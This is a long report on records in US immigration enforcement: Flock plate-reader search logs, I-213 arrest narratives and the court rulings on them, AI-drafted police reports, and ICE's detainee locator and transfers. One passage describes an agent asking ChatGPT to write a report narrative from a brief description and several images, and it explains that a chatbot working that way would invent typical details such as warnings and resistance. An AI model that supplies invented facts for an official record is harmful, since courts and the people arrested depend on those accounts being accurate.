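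The University of Washington researchers asked 48 agencies in their state for logs and sharing settings, and had received records from 35 when they published. They found thousands of searches by agencies around the country for reasons such as "immigration" and "criminal alien." Someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office also ran two searches across 89 networks on May 23, 2025, giving the reason as "ICE." The researchers concluded that these searches almost certainly violated state law, which restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement.

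The Border Patrol also searched Flock data directly. It appeared in the logs of at least 17 Washington agencies, and at least ten police departments had not explicitly given it access. Because the logs named the Border Patrol as the searching agency, the researchers did not have to infer its involvement from an officer's stated reason for a search. They could not tell whether the departments had turned on nationwide sharing without understanding what it allowed, or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access in some other way.

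In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety said that the study contained "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" and that the researchers had not contacted the company. However, Flock had already acknowledged that it had "communicated poorly" and given inaccurate information about federal access.

### What the numbers count

The Danville figure counts searches, not people or arrests. Several of the 4,000 searches could have been for the same vehicle, and some may have concerned crimes such as drug smuggling, which ICE also investigates. But the figure leaves out searches for ICE in which the officer typed only "investigation," and any search that did not include Danville's cameras. The log is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but it can't support a reliable estimate of its extent.

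Adding up totals from different departments would also count some searches repeatedly, because the Yakima searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies. The logs do not show how often a search led officers to someone they arrested.

### Audits, canceled contracts and lawsuits

Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began an audit in June 2025, after reports that Texas police had searched license plate cameras across the country for a woman who had an abortion. His office sampled 12 local police agencies and found that CBP had access to Illinois data through a pilot program, which Flock's leadership had not known about, according to the Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). He ordered Flock to end the access, and the company paused its pilot programs with federal agencies nationwide.

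Giannoulias did not say that CBP had been looking for immigration information, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*. His office soon found that CBP could also get plate data from Forest Park police, who used a Motorola Solutions system, so its access was not limited to Flock.

Flock also stopped out-of-state agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. But in Mountain View, California, officials discovered that a statewide search setting had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 California agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). A separate nationwide setting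 had given federal agencies access. The police chief shut down the cameras on February 2, 2026, and the city council voted unanimously to end the contract.

The group DeFlock counted more than 50 agencies or local governments that canceled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or turned off their cameras in the first seven and a half months of 2026 (reported in Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Springfield, Illinois, decided to keep the system despite the state audit, according to Illinois Times.

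Plaintiffs had sued Flock 23 times in federal court by August 2026, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. In a newer class action, drivers allege that the company violated state law by letting federal and out-of-state police search California license plate data (Richards, *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*, December 3, 2026).

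Searches for ICE continued in states that allow them. Florida's wildlife police ran 38 immigration-related searches in January 2026, according to Ban the Cams' *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. Florida has greatly expanded its participation in 287(g), a program that lets state and local officers enforce immigration law, so these searches may well have been legal.

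### Why so many people could see the searches

The Florida searches became public through a log from Ball State University in Indiana, so no Florida agency had to release any records. David Covucci, a journalist who covers college sports, got the log and shared it with reporters, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

These searches became public largely because many departments held copies of the logs. If one department refused to release its log, a requester could ask another whose cameras the same officer had searched. State public-records laws covered these departments, and many released the logs. By contrast, DHS or its contractor would hold the log of an ELITE search, and a requester might have to sue DHS to get it.

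Officers had also typed their reasons for searching in plain words, so anyone who had the logs could search them for "ICE." They may have been candid partly because they did not expect outsiders to read the logs. The campaign website Have I Been Flocked has since collected records of about 243 million searches from released logs and lets visitors check whether police have searched for a particular plate.

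### What Flock removed from the logs

On December 9, 2025, Flock told police customers that it would shorten the Network Audit. In *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, Flock senior vice president Chris Colwell wrote that the company had seen a third-party website publishing searches and wanted to protect officers and active investigations (Colwell, 2025). Colwell also announced that officers would have to choose an offense type from a list.

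| Information about a search | Camera owner's log in 2025 | Camera owner's log under the announced change | Searching agency's own log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer's name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plate number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reason typed by the officer | Yes | No | Yes, if the officer enters one |
| Offense type | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the cameras found | No | No | No |

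After the change, only the searching agency still held the full entry. Danville's log would no longer show that the Florida deputy had typed "ICE." To learn that, a requester would first need a reason to suspect that particular sheriff, and would then have to get the sheriff's own log under Florida law.

The shorter log still includes an identifier for each search, which Danville could use to ask the sheriff for the full entry. This works only if the identifier stays the same, and critics of Flock have found that it sometimes doesn't. Van Pelt reports in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* that identifiers and timestamps in 3 to 7 percent of records changed daily. Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026) on San Jose, California, found that about 13 percent of records differed between two exports of the same 21 days, made about three weeks apart.

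The cause of these changes is unknown and could be innocent. One agency that seemed to have lost 344 records had changed its name. But a court needs to know whether a log entry is the one Flock wrote at the time of the search. People noticed the changes only because they had two copies to compare.

### How officers can avoid leaving a useful entry

Even the full log depends on officers giving honest reasons. In June 2025, Flock introduced a tool to block searches whose stated reasons were not allowed, but it accepted "investigation" and "hehehe," according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. The list of offense types makes searches easier to count, but an officer who wants to hide a search's purpose can pick an acceptable offense from it.

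Flock plans to require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026, except for emergency searches, which an administrator must review. A case code is a better safeguard than a typed reason because a supervisor can look up the case. But a deputy doing a favor for ICE could enter the code of an unrelated local case. The log would then list the deputy as the searcher and might not include the ICE officer who asked for the search.

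An officer can also let someone else use the system. In August 2026, Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees after accusations that included searching for friends and family and letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. Flock now requires a second proof of identity at login. This makes a borrowed password less useful, but an officer can still run a search while a colleague watches.

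Police can also turn on a hotlist, and the cameras will check every passing plate against it without an officer running a search. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes one such list of vehicles linked to ICE's "Immigration Violators" records. Maass found that the police department in Sparks, Nevada, had this hotlist turned on even though it publicly listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use of its cameras. A count of searches with "ICE" in the reason field would miss every vehicle flagged this way. It would also miss ICE's searches of the plate sightings in CLEAR, which another company collects.

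### The log as a deterrent

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that reports of misuse show the logs are working, because police leaders can use the logs to catch officers. The Washington Post had found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of unauthorized searches, many of them to track romantic partners or relatives. Savannah's police department learned of its employees' misuse through Flock's audit tool. Langley (2026) wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that more than a third of customers had adopted the tool by August and that the company will require the rest to use it by the end of 2026.

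This is a strong argument for keeping logs, but an internal audit works best when an officer breaks department rules. A Florida supervisor who approves of helping ICE would have no reason to report the deputy who searched for Aguilar's truck. The city that owns the cameras might object, but it cannot question the deputy. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian auditors and software that looks for unusual searches, but neither covers the thousands of outside agencies that can search its cameras, according to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, a group that opposes the cameras.

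In August 2026, Flock announced a setting that will let camera owners block outside searches by offense type, including immigration enforcement. The block will depend on the outside officer choosing the correct type.

### Can the public read the logs?

Police have a reasonable concern about publishing full logs, because a suspect who finds his plate in them may change vehicles or destroy evidence. Flock has also warned that officers sometimes type sensitive details about open cases in the reason field.

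The Massachusetts State Police refused to give the ACLU of Massachusetts the logs of their plate-reader searches, arguing that the logs would reveal investigative methods and let criminals learn that police knew about them, though the ACLU had not asked for plate numbers. On September 2, 2026, in the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Parties' Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, Justice Keren Goldenberg found the risk speculative and ruled for the ACLU. She noted that police might be able to withhold particular entries temporarily if releasing them would expose an open case.

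In June, the Delaware attorney general's office rejected a similar argument in *Attorney General Opinion No. 26-IB32* (2026). The city of Milford had refused to name the agencies with access to its cameras, claiming that criminals could use the list to find areas without plate readers. The office concluded that the city had not justified withholding the list, which was not part of any particular investigation.

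Five cities in Washington State refused to release their Network Audits for a different reason, arguing that the reports were not public records because city staff had not reviewed them. According to *Closing the Blinds* by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in the state, state law has barred agencies since March 30, 2026 from releasing the plate sightings, which show where people have driven, but the search logs remain public with identifying details partly redacted.

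The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* requires police to keep detailed search logs for two years but exempts them from the state's public-records law. A court can still order their disclosure or issue a subpoena for them in a criminal or civil case. A lawyer can therefore seek the record of a search for a client's truck through a court case, but a journalist cannot use the public-records law to look for patterns across thousands of searches.

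If plates are redacted, a journalist could still count the searches for ICE, but Aguilar's lawyer could not find his truck among them without a court order or the agency's help. The lawyer would also need the sighting records to know where the truck had been, because the log does not include them. In a Washington case, a judge ruled that requested camera images were public records, but the city had already deleted them after 30 days, according to 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records*.

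In August 2026, Flock cut its default storage period to seven days, although existing customers can keep their current periods. The shorter period protects drivers who are not suspected of anything, but a lawyer may have only a week after an arrest to find out about a search and ask the police to save what the cameras recorded.

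## Arrest reports: who wrote them and when

Once a camera network has deleted its images, the arrest report may be the only account of a stop that a court sees. The report for an immigration arrest is Form I-213. Officers enter the person's name, birth date, nationality, A-number and any immigration and criminal history, then write a narrative of the arrest. An immigration judge may accept the form without hearing from the officer.

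Immigration courts presume that an I-213 is reliable unless the person offers evidence against it, because they assume officials have no motive to write an inaccurate report. That assumption is fair for a birth date copied from a passport but weaker for the narrative, in which an officer explains why his own stop or arrest was legal.

### How courts came to dictate what officers write

The current rules for the narrative come largely from a Chicago lawsuit, *Castañon Nava v. Department of Homeland Security*. After ICE made a series of warrantless arrests in the area in 2018, several of those arrested and two local groups sued. The parties settled, and a federal judge approved the agreement in 2022. ICE agreed to issue a nationwide policy on warrantless arrests, which is the DHS statement that lists six things an officer must put in the I-213. Because the policy was part of the settlement,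 the plaintiffs could go back to the judge if ICE ignored it.

In October 2025, Judge Jeffrey Cummings found that ICE had violated the agreement in 22 arrests, and he extended it into February 2026. He also rejected ICE's practice of letting officers carry blank warrant forms and fill them in at the scene. Officers must record the six facts only for arrests without a warrant, so an officer who could fill in a warrant at the scene would not have to record them.

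In California, a judge extended the duty to document arrests to cover stops as well. In January 2025, the Border Patrol sent about 60 agents to the farm country around Bakersfield, some 300 miles from the border. The people they stopped included Yolanda Aguilera Martinez, a permanent resident who had lived in Kern County for nearly 45 years. According to her declaration, an agent dismissed her valid driver's license as a fake, pushed her to the ground and handcuffed her. He let her go after a friend texted a photo of her green card. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Provisional Class Certification* (2025) notes that the government did not dispute the plaintiffs' evidence.

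An agent who releases someone like Aguilera Martinez has no deportation case to support and little reason to fill in an I-213. Judge Jennifer Thurston's order of April 29, 2025 therefore required Border Patrol agents in the district to write a narrative for every detentive stop of a noncitizen. Each narrative had to include the specific facts the agent knew before the stop, the time of the stop and the time the agent finished writing. The plaintiffs' lawyers could request these records and receive them within seven days.

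According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Kasubhai's February 2026 order in M-J-M-A-'s case requires the government to document the circumstances of any warrantless civil immigration arrest in Oregon and to report on these arrests every thirty days.

All of these orders are based on the idea that an officer who records his reasons promptly is less able to replace them with better ones after talking to a lawyer, and that a judge can compare what he wrote with other evidence.

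### Eleven forms from one morning in Sacramento

Thurston was able to make that comparison after Border Patrol agents raided the Home Depot parking lot in Sacramento on July 17, 2025. The agents had earlier checked day laborers there against CBP databases. In the raid, they arrested eleven noncitizens, along with a U.S. citizen whom they accused of puncturing a government vehicle's tire. The government produced eleven I-213s. Thurston ruled on them in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which she signed on March 11, 2026, and the court made public on April 1.

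The narratives were nearly identical. In each, the agent parked, saw people who were "loitering in stationary locations" and did not look like shoppers, and stepped out of his vehicle. The people looked at him furtively and ran. In all but one, the agent caught the person after a short chase and decided he was likely to escape. Seven of the forms contained the same sentence saying the arrested man had not claimed to own a home or have a steady, legal income. None mentioned race or ethnicity.

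Border Patrol had emailed ICE a template for the encounter. ICE officers, who had not been at the raid, copied it into the forms and changed the name, birth date and country of citizenship. Border Patrol then sent narratives for the individual arrests, but these also shared most of their wording.

Similar wording doesn't prove that anyone lied, since agents who took part in the same operation would have the same background information, and many of the men did run. For that reason, Thurston declined to ban boilerplate, though she warned that copied language could suggest that no agent had assessed the person individually. The more serious problem was that she often could not tell one arrest from another or match a form to the video.

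### One arrest in several versions

Selvin Osbeli Mejia-Diaz, 18, had just finished his junior year of high school. In his declaration, he said he was walking to a clothing store to buy a shirt for a family party when a pickup truck turned around and a masked man jumped out and chased him. He ran about ten steps before the man threw him to the ground. The government pointed out that the store did not open until 9:30 that day, well after he said he had set out.

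The agent who arrested him wrote a draft that day or evening and emailed it to a supervisor. The supervisor rewrote it and sent it to ICE, and someone changed it again before it became the final I-213. In March 2026, after Thurston asked about a man in the video, the agent gave a new account under oath.

| Account | Where the encounter began | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's draft, July 17, 2025 | Apparently in a residential area across the road from Home Depot | The agent approached him for a "consensual encounter" |
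| Supervisor's rewrite | Home Depot parking lot | He ran as soon as the agent got out of his vehicle |
| Final I-213 | Home Depot parking lot, by implication | Several people ran, and the agent chased them |
| Agent's declaration, March 2026 | A residential street near a small bridge | He was already running, slowed to a walk, then ran again when the agent got out |

The rewrite changed the legal basis for the stop. Agents need reasonable suspicion to detain someone, but not for a consensual encounter, which the person is free to leave. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that agents had no reasonable suspicion when they drove into the parking lot and argued that they gained it when people ran. The supervisor had added to Mejia-Diaz's form the fact on which the government's case for the other stops depended. He had also removed a sentence about people running into a residential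 area, which might have alerted a reader that this arrest happened somewhere else. The bridge is about a twelve-minute walk from the store.

The supervisor said he had believed Mejia-Diaz ran from the parking lot like the others, and had edited the draft to make it more accurate. This may well be true. The arresting agent received the new version and thought it was accurate at the time, but he later acknowledged that it could imply the wrong location. Even so, the supervisor's assumption reached the court as a first-person account by an agent who had not written it.

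A second man's form also went through three versions. Agents had gone to a bridge to look for someone else, whom a drone had tracked there, and chased this man when he ran from underneath it. The first version of his I-213 was the template and did not mention the bridge. ICE corrected the form twice, then accidentally sent Border Patrol the first version, which the government gave to the plaintiffs. The final version still described the agents as wearing body armor with Border Patrol markings, but the video showed that they were not. Apart from his running, the final version gave no reason to suspect that he was in the country illegally.

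### Signatures and video

The forms listed at least ten Border Patrol agents as having made the arrests, but none of those agents signed them. Nine ICE deportation officers and four examining officers signed the forms instead.

Emails produced later help explain this. Border Patrol wanted amended forms quickly, so one ICE officer signed all of them for the reviewing official and had a deportation officer sign as the author. ICE told Border Patrol it would need more time to get signatures from the officers who had written them. At the February hearing, before these emails came out, the government's lawyer had said the agents at the scene completed the forms themselves, by typing or dictating.

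A signature matters because it identifies someone a lawyer can question. If Mejia-Diaz's lawyer had called the person who signed his I-213 as a witness, that person could have explained how ICE processed Mejia-Diaz but not why an agent got out of the truck.

The nearly 22-minute video has no sound and leaves parts of the raid out of frame. It supports the government on one important point, because it shows many people running as soon as they saw agents. But it shows unmarked vehicles stopping in a driving lane, while according to the forms, agents parked "in a public access area". One man began to run only after an agent had taken five or six steps toward him. Another got up from the curb and walked away.

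Two of the arrested men, Filiberto De Jesus Rivera-Molina and Isael Lopez Mazariegos, said that agents had grabbed them before they could run, but their I-213s gave the opposite account. Neither man is identifiable in the video, so Thurston had to decide how much weight to give the forms.

### Why the judge would not presume the forms correct

The government argued that the judge should presume the I-213s reliable unless the plaintiffs clearly and convincingly showed otherwise. It cited *Hernandez v. Garland*, a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision that applied the presumption "regardless of the purpose for which the form is used."

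Thurston found that the government had taken the phrase out of context. *Hernandez* concerned immigration court, where the formal rules of evidence do not apply, and the only question was whether the presumption extended from one part of a deportation case to another. In her court, an I-213 was more like a police report. A police report may be admissible for what the officer personally saw, but no rule requires a judge to believe the officer over the person he arrested. Thurston concluded that the disputed parts of the forms deserved no presumption of correctness, and added that the drafts, signatures and video would have given her reason to doubt them anyway.

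The same form can therefore be presumed reliable in Mejia-Diaz's deportation case but carry no special weight in a lawsuit over his arrest. The difference is defensible if the immigration judge uses the form only to establish nationality. It is harder to defend if the judge also relies on the narrative, because a person contesting the narrative in immigration court is less likely to have a lawyer, a video or the drafts.

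Thurston ruled that the Sacramento operation had violated her order. She also refused to let the government fill the gaps with later evidence, because the order required agents to record their reasons at the time. She then made the requirement stricter. Agents had to write their own accounts of each stop, sign and date the final version, and attest that it was true. They also had to explain any background information in enough detail for someone to check it, and disclose the sources if there were several.

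That last requirement came closest to showing when a lead had come from software. The Sacramento forms referred to "intelligence reports" without describing them. If Border Patrol agents had stopped Tomás Aguilar in that district because of an address on a map, citing "intelligence" would no longer have been enough. But the requirement applied only to the Border Patrol in one part of California, and the appeals panel has since lifted the order that imposed it.

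Better forms might still have come too late to help the people arrested. By the time the plaintiffs received the Sacramento forms and investigated, eight of the eleven people were no longer in immigration custody, and ICE had presumably deported them. The plaintiffs asked to receive records within four days instead of seven, but Thurston denied the request, reasoning that a shorter deadline would probably make the records even less detailed.

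### The false report in Oregon

The Oregon order depended on ICE to identify which of its arrests had been made without a warrant. By September 2026, ICE had sent documents on 24 arrests to Innovation Law Lab, the legal group representing the plaintiffs, which alleged that there had been hundreds, according to OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026). (OPB is Oregon's public broadcaster.)

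At a two-day hearing that month, an officer identified as J.G. described a July arrest. He and his partner sat in a Walmart parking lot in southern Oregon, looking up nearby license plates. When a plate matched someone they believed was in the country illegally, they quickly obtained an administrative warrant for the driver, followed the car to a lake, and arrested the driver and his passenger.

In the passenger's I-213, J.G. wrote that before stopping the car he had identified the man by name and learned that he was in the country illegally. On the witness stand, J.G. admitted that he had known neither the man's name nor his immigration status. The plate search had given the officers no reason to suspect the passenger, and the false statement supplied one. Innovation Law Lab argued that the passenger's warrant was invalid because ICE had issued it after the arrest.

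Ariana Garousi, a government lawyer, told Kasubhai that J.G. had made a simple mistake and had not acted maliciously. Kasubhai rejected this on November 2, finding that J.G. had "lied in an official record" to make the arrest appear to be based on a warrant. According to OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026), he reasoned that nobody could know how many other agents had done the same, which called into question every I-213 by ICE officers in Oregon.

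One officer's testimony isn't enough to establish that conclusion, since J.G. may be unusual. But Kasubhai had other evidence of unreliable reports. One form gave California as the location of an Oregon arrest, and many described different arrests in almost the same words. Officers repeatedly wrote that they were unaware of any community ties, which Kasubhai took as a sign that they had not asked.

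The government had counted 13 arrests without a proper warrant. Kasubhai found that officers had made "significantly more than 13" between February and August 2026, because so many of the warrants were invalid, but he did not give a total. Published accounts don't explain how the 13 relate to the 24 arrests for which Innovation Law Lab had received documents.

Kasubhai ordered the government to hand over all its arrest documents, along with body-camera video of arrests from September 1, 2026 onward. The documents should help most with counting, because ICE will no longer decide which arrests the lawyers can examine. The lawyers can also compare the time on each warrant with the time of the arrest, which might have exposed the passenger's warrant without J.G.'s confession. The video order does not cover the July arrest, and a camera will show the stop but probably not the plate search before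 it.

### What the Los Angeles recordings revealed

*Vasquez Perdomo*, the lawsuit over immigration sweeps in Los Angeles, first reached the Supreme Court with much less evidence in the record. In July 2025, Judge Frimpong issued a temporary restraining order that barred officers from stopping people based only on their apparent ethnicity, language, location or type of work.

The government called the order a "sweeping, district-wide injunction" that would affect every immigration stop in the area, according to California Insider's *Appeals Court Maintains Order Restricting Immigration Operations in Los Angeles*. The Ninth Circuit kept most of the order in place. It reasoned that an order against unlawful stops could hardly harm the government if officers were already making only lawful ones, according to PBS SoCal's *Supreme Court Allows Immigration Agents to Resume Roving Patrols in LA*.

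The Supreme Court put the order on hold in September 2025 without giving reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, thought the government had a fair prospect of winning on standing and the Fourth Amendment. He also noted that about 10 percent of the region's population was in the country illegally, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court stays order blocking immigration stops based on race, language* (2025).

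Thurston considered a similar figure in the Sacramento case, where agents had identified two of about twenty day laborers, or about 10 percent, as being in the country illegally. She gave the figure little weight because it left the other 90 percent unclassified. The two judges' questions differed slightly, since Kavanaugh was considering 10 percent together with other factors, but a base rate alone cannot distinguish one man in a parking lot from another.

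After the Supreme Court's order, Frimpong postponed a decision on longer-lasting relief and let the plaintiffs gather evidence quickly. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the government to explain why the court should not hold it in civil contempt for violating a discovery order.

The *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, opens with the resulting evidence. In a deposition, a witness named Airdo testified that when Border Patrol agents see people, "they just chase," whether or not those people are targets. An exhibit summarized the method as "See bodies, chase bodies." Another witness testified that agents chose one location because a team member's friend lived nearby and thought it was a likely place to find "aliens." A third, asked whom he would expect to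 find looking for work in a certain area, mentioned "Older Hispanic males."

In a recording, an agent asked colleagues to send his team wherever they saw "some tonks," a slur that the plaintiffs say refers to the sound of a flashlight hitting a migrant's head. *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026), a MyNewsLA report, adds that agents guessed who was "wet" from people's appearance.

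An officer would be very unlikely to put any of this in an I-213. He might report the friend's tip as information that people without legal status gather in the area, which could be true but incomplete. In a deposition, a lawyer can ask who supplied the information and how that person knew. The Sacramento forms described people as loitering and running, and did not mention ethnicity. In Los Angeles, witnesses and recordings showed what some agents were looking for before anyone ran.

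The new evidence also bears on Kavanaugh's doubts about standing. I-213s can show that particular stops were unlawful, but testimony about how teams choose locations is much better evidence of a continuing practice. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the ACLU Foundation of Southern California, argues that the new record defeats the government's earlier objections to standing.

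Frimpong agreed that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the government had a policy of stopping people because they looked Latino, or Latino and working class. Her October order bars officers in seven counties from relying solely on someone's apparent ethnicity and class, even when the person they are looking for fits that description. A few remarks cannot show how every team behaved, and Frimpong stressed that her ruling was not a final decision. DHS has insisted that its agents act within the law.

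Video also mattered in Frimpong's separate September order on warrantless arrests. The government had said one man was running away before agents questioned him, but the video showed him walking normally and texting, according to ABC News. The plaintiffs said that for many other arrests they had received no record that officers had assessed the risk of escape.

The evidence took more than a year to collect, and officers kept making stops in the meantime. Lawyers in Washington are gathering evidence in a similar way on a smaller scale. In May 2026, Judge Howell allowed them ten written questions and up to five depositions, and barred ICE from relying on the Lyons memo for arrests in the city (*Escobar Molina Order Granting MTE and Discovery*, 2026).

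### Orders that may not last

Appeals courts could still undo the remaining orders. The government has appealed the February injunction in Oregon. The Los Angeles order on stops is also under appeal, according to *Maame Ewusi-mensah Frimpong Ice Injunction Bars 20 Million Search Stops* (Rhodes, 2026), though other coverage has not confirmed this. Frimpong refused to delay her September order on arrests while the government prepared an appeal.

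The government's best argument may be that the plaintiffs lack standing. That argument has already defeated the order in the Sacramento case, and Kavanaugh had doubts about standing in the Los Angeles case. The government can make it without defending the accuracy of any I-213. If it succeeds, the drafts, depositions and recordings already in the court files will remain available, but officers may no longer have to create the records these orders require.

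### When AI writes the first draft

Some police departments use AI to write arrest reports. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft narrative. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice that would spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches."

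Axon has a reasonable defense for not keeping drafts. An officer has not adopted a draft as his own account, and a defense lawyer could embarrass him with a transcription error that he had properly corrected. But his corrections can be the most informative part of the record. Suppose the software writes that a man ran after an officer grabbed his arm, and the officer changes this to say that the man ran when he approached. The officer may have fixed a mistake, or he may have invented a reason for the stop. If only the final report exists, its readers won't know that he changed the account.

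A 2025 California law, SB 524, took effect in January 2026. When police use AI to write any part of an official report, they must disclose this on each page and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that he has reviewed the report and that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on. Under the law, a draft is not the officer's statement, which addresses part of Axon's concern.

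SB 524 governs California's own police agencies, not ICE or the Border Patrol. Even if it covered federal agents, it would not have required anyone to keep the first account of Mejia-Diaz's arrest, because an agent wrote that account himself. Thurston could compare the versions only because the agents had emailed them to each other and the government eventually produced the emails. A rule for immigration arrests would need to cover supervisors' edits and every draft, whether a person or a program wrote it.

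In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, Judge Ellis described body-camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from a brief description and several images. In a footnote, she wrote that the practice further undermined agents' credibility and might explain why their use-of-force reports did not match the video.

Ellis did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error. But the agent's method was much riskier than Draft One's, because a chatbot given one sentence and a few pictures has to either write a vague narrative or invent most of the details. The invented details are likely to be whatever usually appears in such reports, such as shouted warnings and resistance. The Sacramento template had a similar effect without AI, since it described every arrested man as looking furtive and suddenly fleeing.

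A program working from audio could be more accurate than an officer's memory, especially about what people said and in what order. But it would miss what the officer noticed before a stop and any lead that brought him there, such as a plate search or an address, unless he mentioned them aloud while the camera was on. Officers or their software would have to add the lead from another record, and a court would need that record to check what they added.

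## Finding a detained person: the ICE locator and rapid transfers

Lawyers received many of the records in these lawsuits weeks or months after the arrests. Before a lawyer can request any of them, someone has to find the client, often within a day, because ICE may move the client to another state and so to another court. Families and lawyers mainly use the Online Detainee Locator System, an ICE website where anyone can look up an adult in immigration custody.

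### How the locator works

Before ICE launched its online locator in 2010, people had to contact one of its deportation offices to find out where it was holding someone. ICE promised that families and lawyers could search the site "24 hours a day, seven days a week," and told people to call the local field office if a search failed.

A user who has the A-number enters it with the country of birth and gets at most one record, because each number belongs to one person. Everyone else has to enter a first name, last name and country of birth. In 2015, the search page of ICE's *Online Detainee Locator System* warned that a search for John Doe would not find Jon Doe or John Doe-Smith. If officers book Tomás Aguilar under both of his surnames and his wife types only one, her search won't find him. She may not have an A-number either, because ICE may not have given him one until after the arrest.

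ICE's online locator shows detention records that the agency copies from its Enforcement Integrated Database about every 20 minutes, according to its original privacy assessment. The records can still be out of date because ICE gives its staff eight hours to record a release, removal or transfer. CBP generally adds people to the locator after holding them for 48 hours, according to a letter from 36 members of Congress (April 2026).

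AILA's *How to Locate Clients Apprehended by ICE* (2025) cautioned lawyers that the ICE locator may leave out people with pending applications for certain visas for crime victims, and may not list a facility for the first 72 hours. It also does not show whether ICE has deported someone. An empty result can mean a misspelled name, a late booking or a deportation.

### The lawmakers' letter and the September change

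The members of Congress wrote to the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, on April 6 because the locator had become much less reliable since January 2025. Families and lawyers had reported waiting two or three days, and sometimes weeks, for an entry to appear. Reporters could not locate two-thirds of the more than 1,800 men held in July 2025 at "Alligator Alcatraz," a detention site in Florida. Lind (2026), in *ICE Detainees Are Getting "Dislocated" In The System*, also dates the breakdown to 2025.

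The lawmakers also said that people in transit now often disappear from the site's results, sometimes for days. Under ICE's policy, the site was supposed to show a person at the old facility until the new one had booked him in. This change may matter more to lawyers than the delays, because a lawyer with an outdated location at least knows which court to try. In their letter, the lawmakers asked whether ICE had told staff not to update the site until a person reached a "final destination."

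Cuffari replied on August 31, almost five months later. He wrote that the request raised "important questions about due process" but that he did not intend to begin the evaluation, according to a follow-up letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) and colleagues. As of November 22, Warren and her colleagues knew of no new work on it.

Two weeks after Cuffari's reply, ICE removed most people with final removal orders from the locator site, according to three current and former officials cited in the Associated Press' *ICE hides locations of thousands of detainees with final removal orders* (2026). *Lawsuit seeks to block ICE from hiding locations of detainees* (Foley, 2026) reports that the change affected more than 16,000 of the nearly 69,000 people in custody. According to Warren's letter, The Washington Post found that ICE had also barred officers from telling lawyers or relatives a detainee's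 location by phone, so calling the field office no longer helps in these cases.

ICE has neither confirmed nor denied the change. DHS argues that people with final orders have already had due process, and the agencies deny that they are making anyone disappear, saying that detainees can still make phone calls. Many of these people lost their cases before a judge, but others have final orders because they missed a hearing. All of them can still ask to reopen the case, contest removal to a third country or challenge their detention. They usually need a lawyer to do so, and the lawyer needs to know where they are.

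The change also makes matching errors more harmful. Aguilar has no removal order, but software linked his apartment to the file of a man whom a judge ordered deported in 2014. If officers booked Aguilar under that man's A-number, the site would probably omit him too. Fingerprints should catch the mistake, but until they did, his wife would find no record of him and have no way to learn why.

### How often ICE moves people

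ICE has always transferred detainees, but The Marshall Project's *ICE Detained Them, and Then They Vanished* found that it now does so much faster. The reporters used ICE records that the Deportation Data Project, a university-based group, had obtained. Each row covers one person's time in one facility. They grouped the rows into stays and compared the last year of the Biden administration with the first year of Trump's second term.

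The article defines a rapid transfer as one in which a person left for another state less than a day after their first booking. ICE moved nearly 41,700 people this way in Trump's first year back in office, or about 114 a day. That was more than twice the previous year's number and more than one in ten of the people it detained. The number of people with five or more transfers more than tripled, though the article's text does not give the underlying count.

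The reporters also looked for people whom ICE had held in one place for at least 30 days, then moved through at least two more facilities and deported within a week. They found 13,500, again more than double the number from the year before. One was Abdullahi Mohamed, a cab driver in Maine who had reported to ICE regularly for more than two decades under a 2001 removal order. ICE arrested him at a check-in in October 2025 and held him in Massachusetts for over seven weeks. In about five days that December, it moved him to Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas and flew him to Somalia. His family was still trying to learn whether there was time to file a habeas petition.

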